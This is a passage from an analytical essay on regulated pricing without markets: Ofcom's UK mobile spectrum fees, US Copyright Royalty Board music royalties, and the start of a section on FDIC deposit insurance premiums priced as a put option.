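Even in energy, the method works only for the part of the bill that has a market price. The network charges in the cap come from separate price controls that Ofgem sets for pipes and wires, typically for five years, using the same kind of business plans and cost comparisons as Ofwat. Suppliers' running costs have no published price either. For years Ofgem set the allowance for them by raising a 2017 baseline with inflation, and it did not finish a full review of the allowance until 2025.

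## Annual fees for mobile spectrum in the United Kingdom

Ofcom, the communications regulator, charges mobile operators a yearly fee for the airwaves that carry calls and data. The fee should match the market price, but these airwaves have no daily published price like the ones Ofgem uses for gas and power. Operators bid for them only every few years, and some of the most useful frequencies have never been auctioned in Britain. Ofcom therefore has to infer the price from auctions of other frequencies, often held several years ago and in other countries.

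Each licence covers a block of frequencies, measured in megahertz (MHz). Vodafone and O2 obtained licences in the 900 MHz band in 1985, and licences for the 1800 MHz band followed in 1991. The government handed out both bands essentially first-come, first-served, according to the Court of Appeal in *EE Ltd v Office of Communications & Ors* (2017). It auctioned a third band, 2100 MHz, in 2000, and Ofcom set yearly fees for that band once the licences' initial terms had ended. All the money goes to the Treasury.

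### Charging for scarcity

Ofcom charges holders the spectrum's opportunity cost, which is its value to the next-best user, and calls this *administered incentive pricing*. The fee encourages holders to give up frequencies that somebody else could use better. For the three mobile bands, Ofcom assumes that the next-best user is another mobile operator.

Suppose one operator can earn £3 million a year from a block of spectrum and a rival could earn £5 million. If the annual fee is below £3 million, the first operator keeps the block. If the fee is between £3 million and £5 million, the first operator gives the block up and the rival takes it. If the fee is above £5 million, neither wants the block and it goes unused.

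An annual fee for spectrum differs from a charge on a paint factory's effluent. The effluent damages a fishery, whereas an operator that holds a block of spectrum only prevents a rival from using it. The effluent charge is also meant to reduce pollution, but the amount of spectrum is fixed and Ofcom wants all of it in use, so the fee can only affect who uses it. A public body could price a scarce grid connection for a data centre in much the same way, since other customers want the same capacity.

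The example also shows why Ofcom considers it worse to charge too much than too little. A fee that is too low leaves the block with the weaker user and wastes £2 million a year, while a fee above £5 million wastes the whole £5 million. Ofcom said in *Annual Licence Fees for 900 MHz and 1800 MHz frequency bands* (2018) that it had interpreted the evidence conservatively throughout for this reason, even if that made the fees lower. But if Ofcom lowers its estimate to £2.9 million out of caution, the fee no longer gives the weaker user any reason to give up the block.

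### Estimating the value of a megahertz

Ofcom relies mainly on auction bids, because a bidder that understates what spectrum is worth may lose the licence. It estimates a *lump-sum value*, the price of a 20-year licence for one megahertz, and then converts this into a yearly fee.

Britain has held three auctions since 2010 that are relevant to the three bands. The prices below come from Ofcom's figures, as reported by the operator Three (2025) in its response to the latest fee review.

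| Band | Auction | Price per MHz at the time | In September 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MHz | March 2013 | £33.0m | £45.1m |
| 2.6 GHz | March 2013 | £5.5m | £7.5m |
| 2.3 GHz | April 2018 | £5.1m | £6.6m |
| 3.4 GHz | April 2018 | £7.6m | £9.6m |
| 700 MHz | April 2021 | £14.0m | £17.2m |
| 3.6 GHz | April 2021 | £4.2m | £5.2m |

(One gigahertz, or GHz, is 1,000 MHz. Lower frequencies generally cost more because they reach further and penetrate buildings better.)

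For 900 MHz, Ofcom now relies mostly on the 2021 price of 700 MHz, since operators can use the two bands for much the same purposes. The 1800 and 2100 MHz bands have no close match among the British auctions. For these, Ofcom's *Review of Annual Licence Fees* (2024) describes a "distance method", which uses foreign auctions to estimate where a middle band's value lies between the values of a low band and a high band.

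Suppose that in another country a low band sold for the equivalent of £20 million per MHz, 1800 MHz for £11 million and a high band for £5 million. The 1800 MHz price was £6 million above the high band's, which is 40% of the £15 million gap between the low and high bands. In the table of British prices for 2021, the gap between 700 MHz and 3.6 GHz is £12 million. Adding 40% of that gap to the 3.6 GHz price of £5.2 million gives about £10 million for 1800 MHz.

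Ofcom repeats this for many auctions and sorts the results into three tiers. A result belongs in the top tier if competitive bidding set the prices, the bids probably reflected what the spectrum was worth to the bidders rather than an attempt to hinder a rival, and the outcome is informative about Britain. BT, which owns the operator EE, proposed drawing a straight line between the latest British prices for a low band and a high one. Ofcom answered that it had no strong reason to think value falls in a straight line as frequency rises.

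The fees depend heavily on which auction prices Ofcom uses as evidence. The 3.4 and 3.6 GHz bands serve the same purpose, but the inflation-adjusted price fell by almost half between the 2018 and 2021 auctions. Ofcom gave the two results equal weight because it saw competitive bidding in both and no strong evidence that the long-term value had changed. Foreign prices vary even more. In Poland, 800 MHz spectrum sold in 2015 for the equivalent of £144 million per MHz, several times Ofcom's estimate for Britain.

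A new auction does not always help to set annual fees either. In October 2025, three operators each paid £13 million for 1,800 MHz of spectrum at 26 and 40 GHz, or about £7,000 per MHz (Ofcom, 2025). Those frequencies are too different from 900 MHz for the price to be much use in estimating the value of 900 MHz spectrum.

### From a lump sum to a yearly fee

In the second step, which is closer to ordinary arithmetic, Ofcom looks for a yearly fee that would leave an operator indifferent between paying the lump sum today and paying the fee for 20 years. The fees have to add up to more than the lump sum because the operator pays most of them much later.

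Ofcom's *Annual licence fees for 900 MHz and 1800 MHz spectrum* (2013) shows how it calculated a proposed fee. At the time, Ofcom valued 900 MHz spectrum at £25 million per MHz and used an interest rate of 4.2% a year above inflation. At that rate, twenty payments of £1.80 million, one at the start of each year, are worth the same as £25 million paid upfront. Ofcom added 11% because the tax rules treat yearly fees more generously than a lump sum, which brought the proposed annual fee to £1.99 million per MHz.

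By 2025 both inputs had changed. Ofcom combines the interest rate and the tax adjustment into an *annualisation rate*, which is the yearly fee as a share of the lump sum. In July 2025 it set the fee for 900 MHz at £1.032 million per MHz, with an annualisation rate of 6.33%. Dividing the fee by the rate gives a lump sum of about £16.3 million per MHz.

This agrees with Ofcom's account of the decision. In December 2024, Ofcom had proposed a lump sum of £17.2 million, the 2021 price of 700 MHz spectrum adjusted for inflation. In its final statement, quoted in ISPreview's *Ofcom Cuts UK Mobile Licence Fees for 900MHz and 1800MHz by GBP60m* (2025), it reduced the proposed lump sums by 5%, partly because spectrum values might have fallen modestly since the last two auctions and partly out of caution. Taking 5% off £17.2 million leaves £16.34 million, the same figure apart from rounding.

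The previous lump sum, in the same prices, was £24.2 million. Ofcom had therefore lowered its estimate of the spectrum's value by about a third, but the fee fell by only 26% because the cost of borrowing had risen and pushed up the annualisation rate. BT and Three both objected. Three argued that operators would have bid less in 2018 and 2021 if borrowing had cost as much then as it does now. On that view, Ofcom applied a high current interest rate to bids made when rates were low. The objection has some force, although Ofcom's cautious reading of the bids offsets at least part of the effect.

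### Twenty-three years of fees

The table below shows the total fees for the 900 and 1800 MHz bands. The figures for October 2013, December 2018 and July 2025 are Ofcom's fee per MHz multiplied by the amount of spectrum operators held.

| Date | Event | Yearly fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The government sets the rates that operators were still paying in 2018 | about £65m |
| December 2010 | The government directs Ofcom to raise the fees to reflect full market value | about £65m |
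| March 2013 | The auction of 800 MHz and 2.6 GHz ends | about £65m |
| October 2013 | Ofcom makes its first proposal | £309m proposed |
| September 2015 | Ofcom sets new fees | £200m |
| November 2017 | The Court of Appeal quashes them | about £65m |
| December 2018 | Ofcom sets the fees again, from 31 January 2019 | £191m |
| March 2024 | BT asks for a review, which Ofcom opens in July | £244m by October |
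| July 2025 | Ofcom cuts the fees per MHz by 26%, from 30 September | £181m |

The government deliberately set the first rates low. A report commissioned in 1996 had recommended a tenfold increase to reflect opportunity cost, but the government chose half that amount and phased it in over three years from 1999. Ofcom took over setting the rates in 2004 and left them unchanged while it considered whether operators could use the old bands for 3G services. Disputes between Ofcom and the operators then delayed both 3G use of the old bands and the next auction.

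Ministers lost patience and issued the 2010 direction. It made the licences indefinite and tradable, ordered an auction, and required Ofcom to revise the fees afterwards so that they "reflect the full market value" of the frequencies. The government estimated that leaving the whole package to Ofcom could have meant a further delay of six to nine months.

After the auction, Ofcom first proposed raising the fees almost fivefold. It then consulted for another two years, taking more European auctions into account and reconsidering how to allow for inflation. It finally set annual fees of £80.3 million for the 900 MHz band and £119.3 million for the 1800 MHz band (TelecomTV, *Ofcom sets new annual licence fees for mobile spectrum*, 2015). The total was about a third below the first proposal but still three times what operators had been paying.

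### The fees that Ofcom had to give back

EE's yearly bill rose from about £25 million to £75 million, and the company went to court. During the consultation, operators had asked Ofcom to consider how higher fees would affect competition and investment, as British and European law normally required. Ofcom refused, saying that the direction obliged it to charge full market value and left it no discretion.

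The High Court agreed with Ofcom in 2016, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 22 November 2017. The judges held that ministers could direct how Ofcom used its power to set fees, but could not excuse it from the duties Parliament had attached to that power. They read "reflect" to mean something like "based on", so Ofcom should have estimated the market value first and then asked whether a fee at that level served its other duties. The judges did not find that £200 million was too much, and by then nobody was asking them to rule on how Ofcom had calculated it.

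In 2018, Ofcom completed the step it had missed and still decided to charge market value. The new fees totalled about 4% less than those the court had quashed, before adjusting for inflation.

The operators had paid £337 million under the unlawful rules, compared with £119 million due under the old ones, and they sued for the difference. Ofcom argued that it could and would have lawfully charged nearly as much, so it should repay only the amount above that hypothetical fee. The High Court rejected this argument in May 2019. The Commercial Court's *Vodafone v Ofcom case summary* (2019) explains that a court should not imagine alternative legislation that nobody had made.

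In *Vodafone & others v. OFCOM* (2020), the Court of Appeal upheld the result. The judges reasoned that there would be little point in challenging a public body's unlawful charges if the body could keep them by showing that it might have imposed them lawfully. The amounts due came to £218 million.

| Operator | Paid under the 2015 rules | Due under the old rules | To be returned |
|---|---|---|---|
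| EE | £139.8m | £57.4m | £82.4m |
| Vodafone | £76.2m | £21.9m | £54.4m |
| Telefónica (O2) | £76.2m | £21.9m | £54.4m |
| Three | £44.4m | £17.5m | £26.9m |

At least Vodafone already had its money back by then, according to TelcoTitans' *Operators keep hold of licence fee ‘windfall’*. Lord Justice Underhill, one of the judges, accepted that such a ruling may sometimes look like a windfall for the payer, and added that the government can ask Parliament to validate a charge retrospectively. Ofcom had no power to set fees for past years, so it could not make a true-up like Ofwat's.

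Ofcom's procedural error therefore cost the Treasury far more than any plausible error in its valuation would have. Operators in effect paid the 2002 rates until the end of January 2019, almost six years after the auction meant to inform new ones. The gap between the old and new rates was roughly £130 million a year, so the Treasury went without about £750 million. Some of the delay was unavoidable because Ofcom needed time to study the bids and consult, but more than three years of it resulted from the decision to skip one stage of the reasoning.

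### Fees that rose while prices fell

Between reviews, Ofcom raises the fees each year in line with consumer prices. It assumes that the value of spectrum keeps pace with inflation unless there is evidence otherwise. Ofcom has no fixed control period. It will consider a new valuation if someone shows that a fee has become materially different from the market value, but its policy is normally to wait at least five years before reviewing a fee.

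Inflation after 2021 pushed up the indexed fees while auction prices fell. The fee for 900 MHz spectrum rose 27%, from £1.093 million per MHz in 2018 to about £1.39 million by October 2024. The 26% cut in 2025 therefore mostly reversed six years of indexing, leaving the fee about 6% below its 2018 level in cash terms.

All the operators wanted Ofcom to stop adjusting old auction prices for inflation, and three of them hired economists to help make the case:

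- BT commissioned Aetha, which studied 217 spectrum awards in 75 countries and found that prices had fallen by 7% to 16% a year since 2016, before inflation. In BT's *Ofcom's review of annual licence fees (ALFs)* (2025), the company asked Ofcom to reduce past values by 5% for every year since the auction.
- Vodafone used Frontier Economics, which pointed to the falling share prices of the operators' parent companies. Frontier Economics (2024) also argued that Ofcom was using inflation as a substitute for regular reviews.
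- Virgin Media O2 used NERA, which argued that even the original cash prices probably overstated current values. In Virgin Media O2's *Ofcom Review of Annual Licence Fees Consultation* (2025), the company said market values had fallen in cash terms while its fees had risen.

The operator Three argued separately that supply and demand had both changed. Operators had access to 567 MHz of spectrum after the 2013 auction and 1,117 MHz after the 2021 one. Growth in mobile data traffic slowed from about 40% a year between 2016 and 2021 to 18% in 2024. Three also argued that if values had really held steady since 2018, Ofcom must have set the fees too high in the first place, since it now agreed they were too high.

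Ofcom looked at profits instead. The four operators' combined profits before interest, tax and depreciation were 8% higher in real terms in 2023 than in 2018, although 15% below their 2020 peak. Ofcom also noted that all four raised their customers' contract prices by 3.9 percentage points more than inflation in both 2023 and 2024. These increases weaken the operators' complaint about a fee that rises only with inflation.

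The operators nevertheless had the stronger argument. Auctions measure the value of spectrum directly, while profits are only indirect evidence of it, and most of the auction evidence suggested that the value had fallen. The size of the fall is less clear, because Aetha's figures depend on which countries held auctions in which years, and a high reserve price in one country can distort the average. Freezing the fee in cash terms, as Virgin Media O2 suggested, would also have been a guess. Ofwat's index for the cost of new borrowing works better because it follows the cost that the allowance has to cover, whereas consumer prices have no such connection with the price of spectrum.

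In its final decision, Ofcom (2025) cut the fees for 900 and 1800 MHz by 26%, rather than the 21% it had proposed, and raised the fee for 2100 MHz by 6% rather than 12%. Total fees for the three bands fell from around £325 million a year to £265 million. The new fees for the first two bands took effect on 30 September 2025, 18 months after BT's request, and the fee for 2100 MHz followed on 28 October. BT had wanted its bill to be £36 million lower than Ofcom first proposed, and the final decision lowered it by about £6 million.

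The review had some of the conditions for capture that Stigler described. A few companies stood to save £60 million a year, while the cost to the public was less than £1 a person. In *Ofcom cuts the cost of spectrum for mobile phones*, Frontier Economics says its analysis helped inform the final decisions. But Ofcom had good reason to cut the fees, and it rejected most of what BT asked for. The operators gained far more from the long survival of the 2002 rates, which resulted more from litigation and delay than from a regulator's wish to please them.

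### Did the fees move any spectrum?

The fees should be judged by whether they shifted spectrum to better uses, since raising money was never their official purpose. Ofcom's records list the same holdings in the 900 MHz and 1800 MHz bands in December 2018, just before the fees almost tripled, and in December 2024. On both dates, Vodafone and O2 each held 34.8 MHz in the 900 MHz band and 11.6 MHz in the 1800 MHz band, while EE held 90 MHz and Three held 30 MHz in the 1800 MHz band.

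Two explanations fit this record. The operators that valued the spectrum most may already have held it, so the fees had no misallocation to correct. Or operators may have had reasons to keep their spectrum that outweighed a fee of this size. Neither explanation gives much support to the idea that the fees changed behaviour.

Martin Cave, the economist whose 2002 review for the government recommended combining auctions, trading and spectrum pricing, no longer supports the fees for mobile operators. According to Three, Cave and the consultancy Analysys Mason concluded in a joint report that tradable mobile spectrum does not need yearly fees to be used efficiently, and recommended that future licences run indefinitely without them. Cave's change of mind carries some weight because he had proposed the policy, but Three was quoting the report to get its own fees abolished.

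The argument depends on trading, which the example of the two operators left out. If the holder earns £3 million a year from a block and its rival could earn £5 million, the rival can offer £4 million a year for it. Both gain, and the block changes hands without any annual fee. If the holder refuses, it gives up the £4 million, so it already faces the opportunity cost. Three accepts that fees are useful where a licence holder cannot sell, but operators have been able to trade these licences since 2011.

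Ofcom considered these points in a review completed in January 2024. It concluded that the fees were still a valuable tool, but acknowledged that they depend on having enough auctions to compare and on the regulator's judgement. According to the mobile operator Three, Ofcom gave two reasons. Operators trade spectrum too rarely to observe a market price. An operator may also keep a block it hardly needs because it might want it later or because selling would strengthen a competitor.

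Ofcom's first reason is sound but limited. A manager may overlook the chance to sell spectrum when nobody has made an offer, but will notice an invoice. However, Britain had only four mobile operators, and now has three since Vodafone and Three merged, so a willing seller could easily find a buyer. Ofcom's second reason is weaker. Suppose the holder earns £3 million a year from the block and values keeping it from the rival at another £3 million. It will refuse an offer of £5 million, and it will also pay a fee of £5 million. Only a fee above £6 million would make it give up the block, and that is more than the rival would pay.

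The fees may even have hindered trading. Until 30 October 2025, an operator had to pay any instalments of its annual fee that were due before it could transfer a licence. Ofcom removed this rule, saying in its *Decision to amend the Mobile Trading Regulations* (2025) that the change could reduce barriers to trade. Ofcom has kept the wider policy of incentive pricing, though, and decided in March 2026 to extend it to ground stations that serve low-orbit satellites, where demand for spectrum has grown quickly (Ofcom's *Updating fees for Satellite Gateways* (2025)).

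One case casts doubt on whether trading alone is enough. The 2000 auction included about 20 MHz of "unpaired" spectrum near 2100 MHz, which three of the operators still hold. Nobody in Britain has ever used it for ordinary high-powered mobile services. It has never carried an annual fee, and the right to sell it did not bring it into use. A fee might have persuaded the operators to return the spectrum years ago, or might have made no difference if it was worth almost nothing to anyone else. Ofcom did not test this, and in December 2023 it decided to revoke the licences with five years' notice and charge no fee in the meantime.

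## Music royalties set by the US Copyright Royalty Board

The US Copyright Royalty Board sets prices for music that the owners have no right to withhold. Nobody bids for this music, so the Board has no auction prices to look at, as Ofcom does when it prices spectrum. Its three judges have to decide what the price would have been in a market where owners could refuse to license their music. They work much like a court, with the companies that pay royalties on one side and the owners who receive them on the other.

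### A licence the owner cannot refuse

A *compulsory licence* lets anyone who meets certain legal conditions use a copyrighted work at a set rate without asking the owner. It saves a service with millions of songs from negotiating with every songwriter.

A recorded song normally involves two copyrights. The songwriter or a publisher owns the song, and a record company usually owns the recording. For on-demand streaming services such as Spotify, the compulsory licence covers the song but not the recording, so record companies can bargain freely with these services. The licence does cover recordings on internet radio, or *webcasting*, where listeners cannot choose the next track.

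Congress created the current system in 2004. According to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Recent Announcements* (2026), the Librarian of Congress appoints the board's three judges to staggered six-year terms. Each judge needs a law degree and at least seven years of legal experience. One must know copyright law well, another must know economics, and the third must have spent at least five years as a judge or in a similar role.

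The judges usually set rates for five years, and some rates rise each year with consumer prices. The royalty for a song on a CD or vinyl record, or in a download, will be 13.6 cents in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026).

### Imagining a free market

For webcasting, the law requires the judges to set the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on. In 2018, Congress extended this standard to song royalties for rates starting in 2023. The older test for songs had several aims, including a fair return for the songwriter and a fair income for the service.

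Real deals for the licensed music are poor evidence of what a willing buyer would pay. If the legal rate is $2 per thousand plays, no webcaster will agree to $2.50, and no record company will accept $1.50 unless it gets something else in return. The deals therefore cluster around whatever rate the judges chose last time. (The plans for AI royalties in India and Australia would raise the same difficulty.)

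Economists for the two sides estimate the royalty rate in two ways. One is to adjust a *benchmark* from a neighbouring market. Suppose an on-demand service charges $10 a month and pays record companies $6. An internet radio service that charges $5 might then owe the same 60%, or $3. If its average subscriber hears 1,000 songs a month, the rate is $0.003 per play.

The 60% is the weak point, because an on-demand service can hardly attract subscribers without the catalogues of all three major record companies, so each can hold out for a high price. The judges try to reduce such a benchmark to what companies would charge if they had to compete, and the parties argue at length about the size of the reduction.

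The other method is a bargaining model. Judges have often heard evidence based on the *Shapley value*, which divides a joint profit according to what each party contributes. The economist imagines the parties arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds to the profit. Suppose a songwriter, a record company and a streaming service can earn $100 together but nothing if any of them is missing. Only the last to arrive adds anything, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets about $33.

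If one company owns both the song and the recording, there are only two parties, and the streaming service gets $50. The service's share has risen by half only because the economist counted the parties differently. In the case about streaming royalties for 2018 to 2022, Spotify's economist, Leslie Marx, treated the owners of songs and recordings as one party, while the publishers' experts treated them as separate. Marx reasonably wanted to remove the extra market power that separate owners have when a service needs all of them, but the model cannot show how much of that power a fair price should include.

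### The streaming case

The judges opened that case in January 2016. Under an earlier settlement, services had generally owed songwriters and publishers 10.5% of their revenue. In January 2018, two of the three judges raised this *headline rate* in yearly steps to 15.1%, while the third dissented.

The two judges also changed an alternative calculation, which bases the songwriters' royalty on what a service pays record companies and applies when it gives a larger sum. Suppose a service has a million subscribers who each pay $10 a month, or $120 million a year in total. At 15.1% of that revenue, it owes $18.1 million. The alternative was 26.2% of its payments to record companies. If those payments are $66 million, the alternative comes to $17.3 million, so the service still owes $18.1 million. If the record companies raise their price to $80 million, the alternative rises to $21 million and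 the service owes that instead.

The old rules had capped this calculation at 80 cents per subscriber a month for an ordinary subscription, or $9.6 million in the example. The judges removed the cap, so a royalty set by a public body would have depended partly on unregulated prices negotiated between private firms.

The streaming services appealed. In August 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside much of the decision in *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board*. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) lists three faults that the court found:

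- The judges had not given the parties adequate notice that they might combine a new rate structure with higher, uncapped rates.
- They had not explained why they rejected the earlier settlement as a benchmark.
- They had changed the definition of revenue from bundled products after their initial decision, without identifying a legal power to do so.

As in Ofcom's case, the court objected to how the Board had reached its figure and did not find that 15.1% was too high.

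The judges then took more evidence, heard oral argument in March 2022 and ruled that July. The panel had a new member by then, and a majority chose the old settlement as the best benchmark. They kept its structure, including the cap, but raised its rate from 10.5% to 15.1%. Suzanne Barnett, one of the two judges behind the original decision, dissented from the return to the old structure. Songwriters kept the higher headline rate, and the services regained their protection against rising payments to record companies.

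Turning the ruling into regulations took another 13 months, partly because the two sides disagreed about the alternative rates for nine types of service. The final rule appeared on 10 August 2023, more than seven months after the period it covered had ended. The judges had already published the rates for 2023 to 2027 in December 2022. Those rates came from a settlement and rose from 15.1% to 15.35%.

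### Paying the difference

The final rule applied to the whole period from 2018, so services had to recalculate past royalties and pay any shortfall. The table shows how much more a service with $1 billion in yearly revenue owed at the headline rate than at 10.5%.

| Year | Headline rate | Extra owed above 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11.4% | $9m |
| 2019 | 12.3% | $18m |
| 2020 | 13.3% | $28m |
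| 2021 | 14.2% | $37m |
| 2022 | 15.1% | $46m |

What a service actually owed depended on what it had already paid. Many services had paid the new rates until the court set them aside and then returned to the old ones, so most of their shortfall came from 2021 and 2022. A service of this size that had paid only 10.5% in those two years owed another $83 million for them.

The change had a larger proportional effect on *mechanical* royalties, one part of songwriters' income. The headline rate is "all-in", which means that a service first subtracts the separate royalties it pays for public performance of the songs, and the remainder is the mechanical royalty. If performance royalties come to 6% of revenue, the mechanical royalty roughly doubled, from 4.5% under the old rate to 9.1% under the 2022 rate, while the headline rate rose by less than half.

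Unlike Ofcom, the judges could correct their error with a retroactive adjustment (a "true-up"), so songwriters eventually received the higher rate. But songwriters who needed the money in 2021 had to wait until at least 2023, and services had to set subscription prices without knowing what a stream would cost them.

A true-up also requires a record of the quantities on which the charge is based. Streaming services count their plays and revenue anyway, so they could rerun the calculation. An AI developer could do the same only if it had recorded which works it trained on.

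### What counts as revenue

A royalty set as a percentage of revenue grows with the business and needs no inflation adjustment, but somebody has to decide which revenue comes from music. If a customer buys music and video together, no receipt shows how much of the price was for the music.

Suppose a service sells music for $10 a month, video for $8, or both for $12. The judges and the parties have used three definitions of music revenue from such a bundle in recent years, and each produces a different royalty from the same sale.

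| Definition of music revenue | Music revenue | Royalty at 15.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the bundle minus the separate price of the video (initial decision of January 2018, restored in 2023) | $4.00 | $0.60 |
| Separate price of the music (the change that the court rejected) | $10.00 | $1.51 |
| Share of the bundle's price, in proportion to the separate prices (since 2023) | $6.67 | $1.01 |

The change of definition could therefore matter more to a songwriter than the long fight over the headline rate.

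Spotify made use of the third definition in March 2024. Its premium plan cost $10.99 a month and had recently begun to include 15 hours of audiobooks, which Spotify also started selling separately for $9.99. The company told the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), the non-profit body that collects the royalties, that the premium plan was now a bundle. On those prices, music makes up 52% of the total, so the revenue that counts for the headline rate falls from $10.99 to $5.76 per subscriber. (The alternative based on payments to record companies limits the loss to songwriters.)

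The size of the discount depends on the price Spotify chooses for its separate audiobook plan. If that price were $4.99, music would make up 69% of the combined price. The audiobook price affects the royalty on every premium subscription, even if few people buy the separate plan.

The MLC sued in May 2024, arguing that Spotify had relabeled its plan without changing what subscribers got. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2025, reasoning that audiobooks are a different product from music and have more than token value. The judge later allowed the MLC to revise its complaint. A further ruling left Spotify's victory in place for now, but the case continues, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026).

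Spotify's reading may well be correct, since the publishers had accepted the definition in a settlement and audiobooks do cost money to supply. The definition is more at fault, because it relies on a firm's own list prices. A levy on AI revenue would have the same weakness if a developer bundled its model with office software or cloud storage.

Correcting a definition is also slow. The royalty judges can interpret their own rules, but in another royalty dispute the appeals court held that such an interpretation was not binding and that a music service could not appeal it. According to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2026), this left a trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. The surest remedy may be to correct the definition for the next rate period, 2028 to 2032. The judges opened that case in January 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other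 streaming services want* (2026) reported that Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Pandora and Google had filed their proposals by October. A change that Spotify made in 2024 could therefore affect royalties until the end of 2027.

### Webcasters still waiting for a price

Most webcasting royalties are charged more simply, per *performance*, which is one recording played to one listener. A song that reaches 10,000 listeners counts as 10,000 performances. A webcaster can't reduce that count by adding audiobooks to its subscription.

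The rate for free commercial services rose from $0.0018 to $0.0021 per performance in 2021, according to Radio World's *CRB Raises Webcasting Royalty Rates* (2021). Inflation adjustments raised it to $0.0025 by 2025. The judges opened the case to set rates for 2026 to 2030 in January 2024. In April 2025, the National Association of Broadcasters agreed new rates for its industry with SoundExchange, a non-profit that represents artists and the owners of recordings. They start at $0.0028 in 2026 and reach $0.0032 in 2030 (SoundExchange (2025)). The cost of playing a song to 10,000 listeners therefore rises from $25 in 2025 to $32 in 2030.

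Other parties, including Pandora and its owner Sirius XM, went to a hearing. The chief judge had retired, and the Librarian appointed an interim replacement in April 2025 and later another, Trevor Jefferson. Jefferson had missed the closing arguments, so the judges heard supplemental ones on 13 February 2026, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Announcements* (2026). The new rates should have applied from 1 January.

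The judges published rules for the settled rates in March 2026, but by July they had not announced a decision on the contested ones. Until they do, commercial webcasters without a settlement must keep paying the 2025 rates and reconcile the difference afterwards, according to SoundExchange's *2026 Commercial Webcaster Memo* (2025). Because the board has only three judges, one departure can delay new rates for a whole industry.

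Such delays are common when parties fight to the end:

| Royalty | Case opened | Final rates published |
|---|---|---|
| Webcasting, 2011–2015 | 2009 | April 2014 |
| Streaming of songs, 2018–2022 | 2016 | August 2023 |
| Webcasting, 2021–2025 | 2019 | October 2021 |
| Streaming of songs, 2023–2027 (settled) | 2021 | December 2022 |
| Webcasting, 2026–2030 (settled rates) | 2024 | March 2026 |
| Webcasting, 2026–2030 (contested rates) | 2024 | none by July 2026 |

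The pandemic delayed the decision on rates for 2021 to 2025. A 2012 ruling that the judges' appointments were unconstitutional forced them to reconsider the rates for 2011 to 2015. The longest delay was over a minor charge, the $500 minimum fee for non-commercial webcasters from 2006 to 2010. The Copyright Royalty Board (2014) announced its final decision on that fee in October 2014, almost four years after the period ended.

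### Who can afford to argue

Filing a petition to take part in a rate case costs $150, but the main expense is years of work by lawyers and economists, which few songwriters or small webcasters can afford. In the 2026–2030 webcasting case, the owners' side includes the three major record companies, an association of independent labels and two performers' unions. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Case information* lists five parties that withdrew, including Google and the much smaller webcaster AccuRadio. Parties withdraw for different reasons, including settlements, so the withdrawals alone do not show that anyone left because of the cost.

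The cost does bring a benefit, because the parties check each other's claims. Ofwat's staff have to find the errors in a water company's plan mostly by themselves, whereas a record company that exaggerates the value of its catalogue faces opponents with the money and the motive to prove it wrong. Both sides must also hand over documents, including confidential contracts, which narrows the gap between what they know and what the judges know. Stigler's account of capture assumes that the people who pay are scattered and inattentive, but Amazon, Google and Spotify are concentrated and attentive. The mixed result of the streaming case does not look like capture by one side.

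Settlements are quicker than decisions by the judges, and they set most of the rates in the current webcasting case. They also draw on what each side knows about its own business. But the terms depend on what the parties expect the judges to do if talks fail, so an error in one decision can carry over into later agreements. Settlements can also bind people who did not negotiate them. Those people may comment on a proposed settlement, but commenting helps only if somebody notices the problem.

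In 2021, large publishers and record companies agreed to keep the royalty for songs on CDs, vinyl and downloads at 9.1 cents, its level since 2006. The three largest record companies belonged to the same corporate groups as the three largest publishers, so each group was on both sides of the deal. Independent songwriters objected, including George Johnson, who represents himself in these cases. The judges withdrew the proposal in March 2022 (Copyright Royalty Board, 2026). A new agreement raised the rate by almost a third, to 12 cents, and added inflation adjustments that will bring it to 13.6 cents in 2027.

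Small parties can sometimes affect the outcome, at least when a settlement is plainly one-sided and the judges are willing to reject it. The greater danger seems to be an agreement between large parties at the expense of people who aren't part of the negotiations. For AI, adversarial hearings would suit royalties for training data better than charges for accidents, because publishers and record companies can hire their own economists, while the future victims of an accident don't yet know they will be harmed.

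## Deposit insurance premiums in the United States

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges banks premiums to cover failures that may be decades away. If a bank fails, the FDIC repays each depositor up to $250,000 from a fund that holds these premiums and is backed by the Treasury. Failures tend to cluster, and some years have none, so recent losses are a poor guide to the next one. An insurer may therefore not discover that its premiums are too low until the fund is empty.

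### The guarantee as an option

In *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, the economist Robert Merton (1977) worked out what a bank should pay for the guarantee by treating it as a *put option*, a right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and its loans and securities turn out to be worth only $90 million. The owners give up the bank, and the FDIC pays the depositors $100 million, takes over the assets, and loses $10 million. In effect, the owners have sold the FDIC their assets for $100 million. If the assets are worth more than the deposits, the owners keep the bank and don't use the option.

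Merton could therefore use the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973 for options on shares. The fair premium is:

g = N(y + σ√T) − (V/D) × N(y)

where y = [ln(D/V) − σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

- g is the fair premium for the whole period, per dollar of deposits.
- V is the market value of the bank's assets today.
- D is today's value of what the bank owes its depositors. (The formula assumes that the bank has no other debts.)
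- σ is the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in their value.
- T is the length of the guarantee in years.
- N(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, a bank might have assets worth 110% of its deposits and a one-year guarantee. If volatility is 5%, y is −1.931 and the premium is N(−1.881) − 1.1 × N(−1.931) = 0.02997 − 0.02940 = 0.00057, or about 0.06% of deposits. If volatility is 10%, y is −1.003 and the premium is 0.1832 − 0.1737, or about 0.95% of deposits.

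| Asset volatility | Chance of a shortfall | Average shortfall, if there is one | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.9% of deposits | 0.06% |
| 7.5% | 10.9% | 3.5% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 18.3% | 5.2% | 0.95% |
| 15% | 28.8% | 8.7% | 2.50% |

(These are the chances implied by market prices. They are usually higher than the true frequencies, because investors want extra pay for risks that strike in bad times.)

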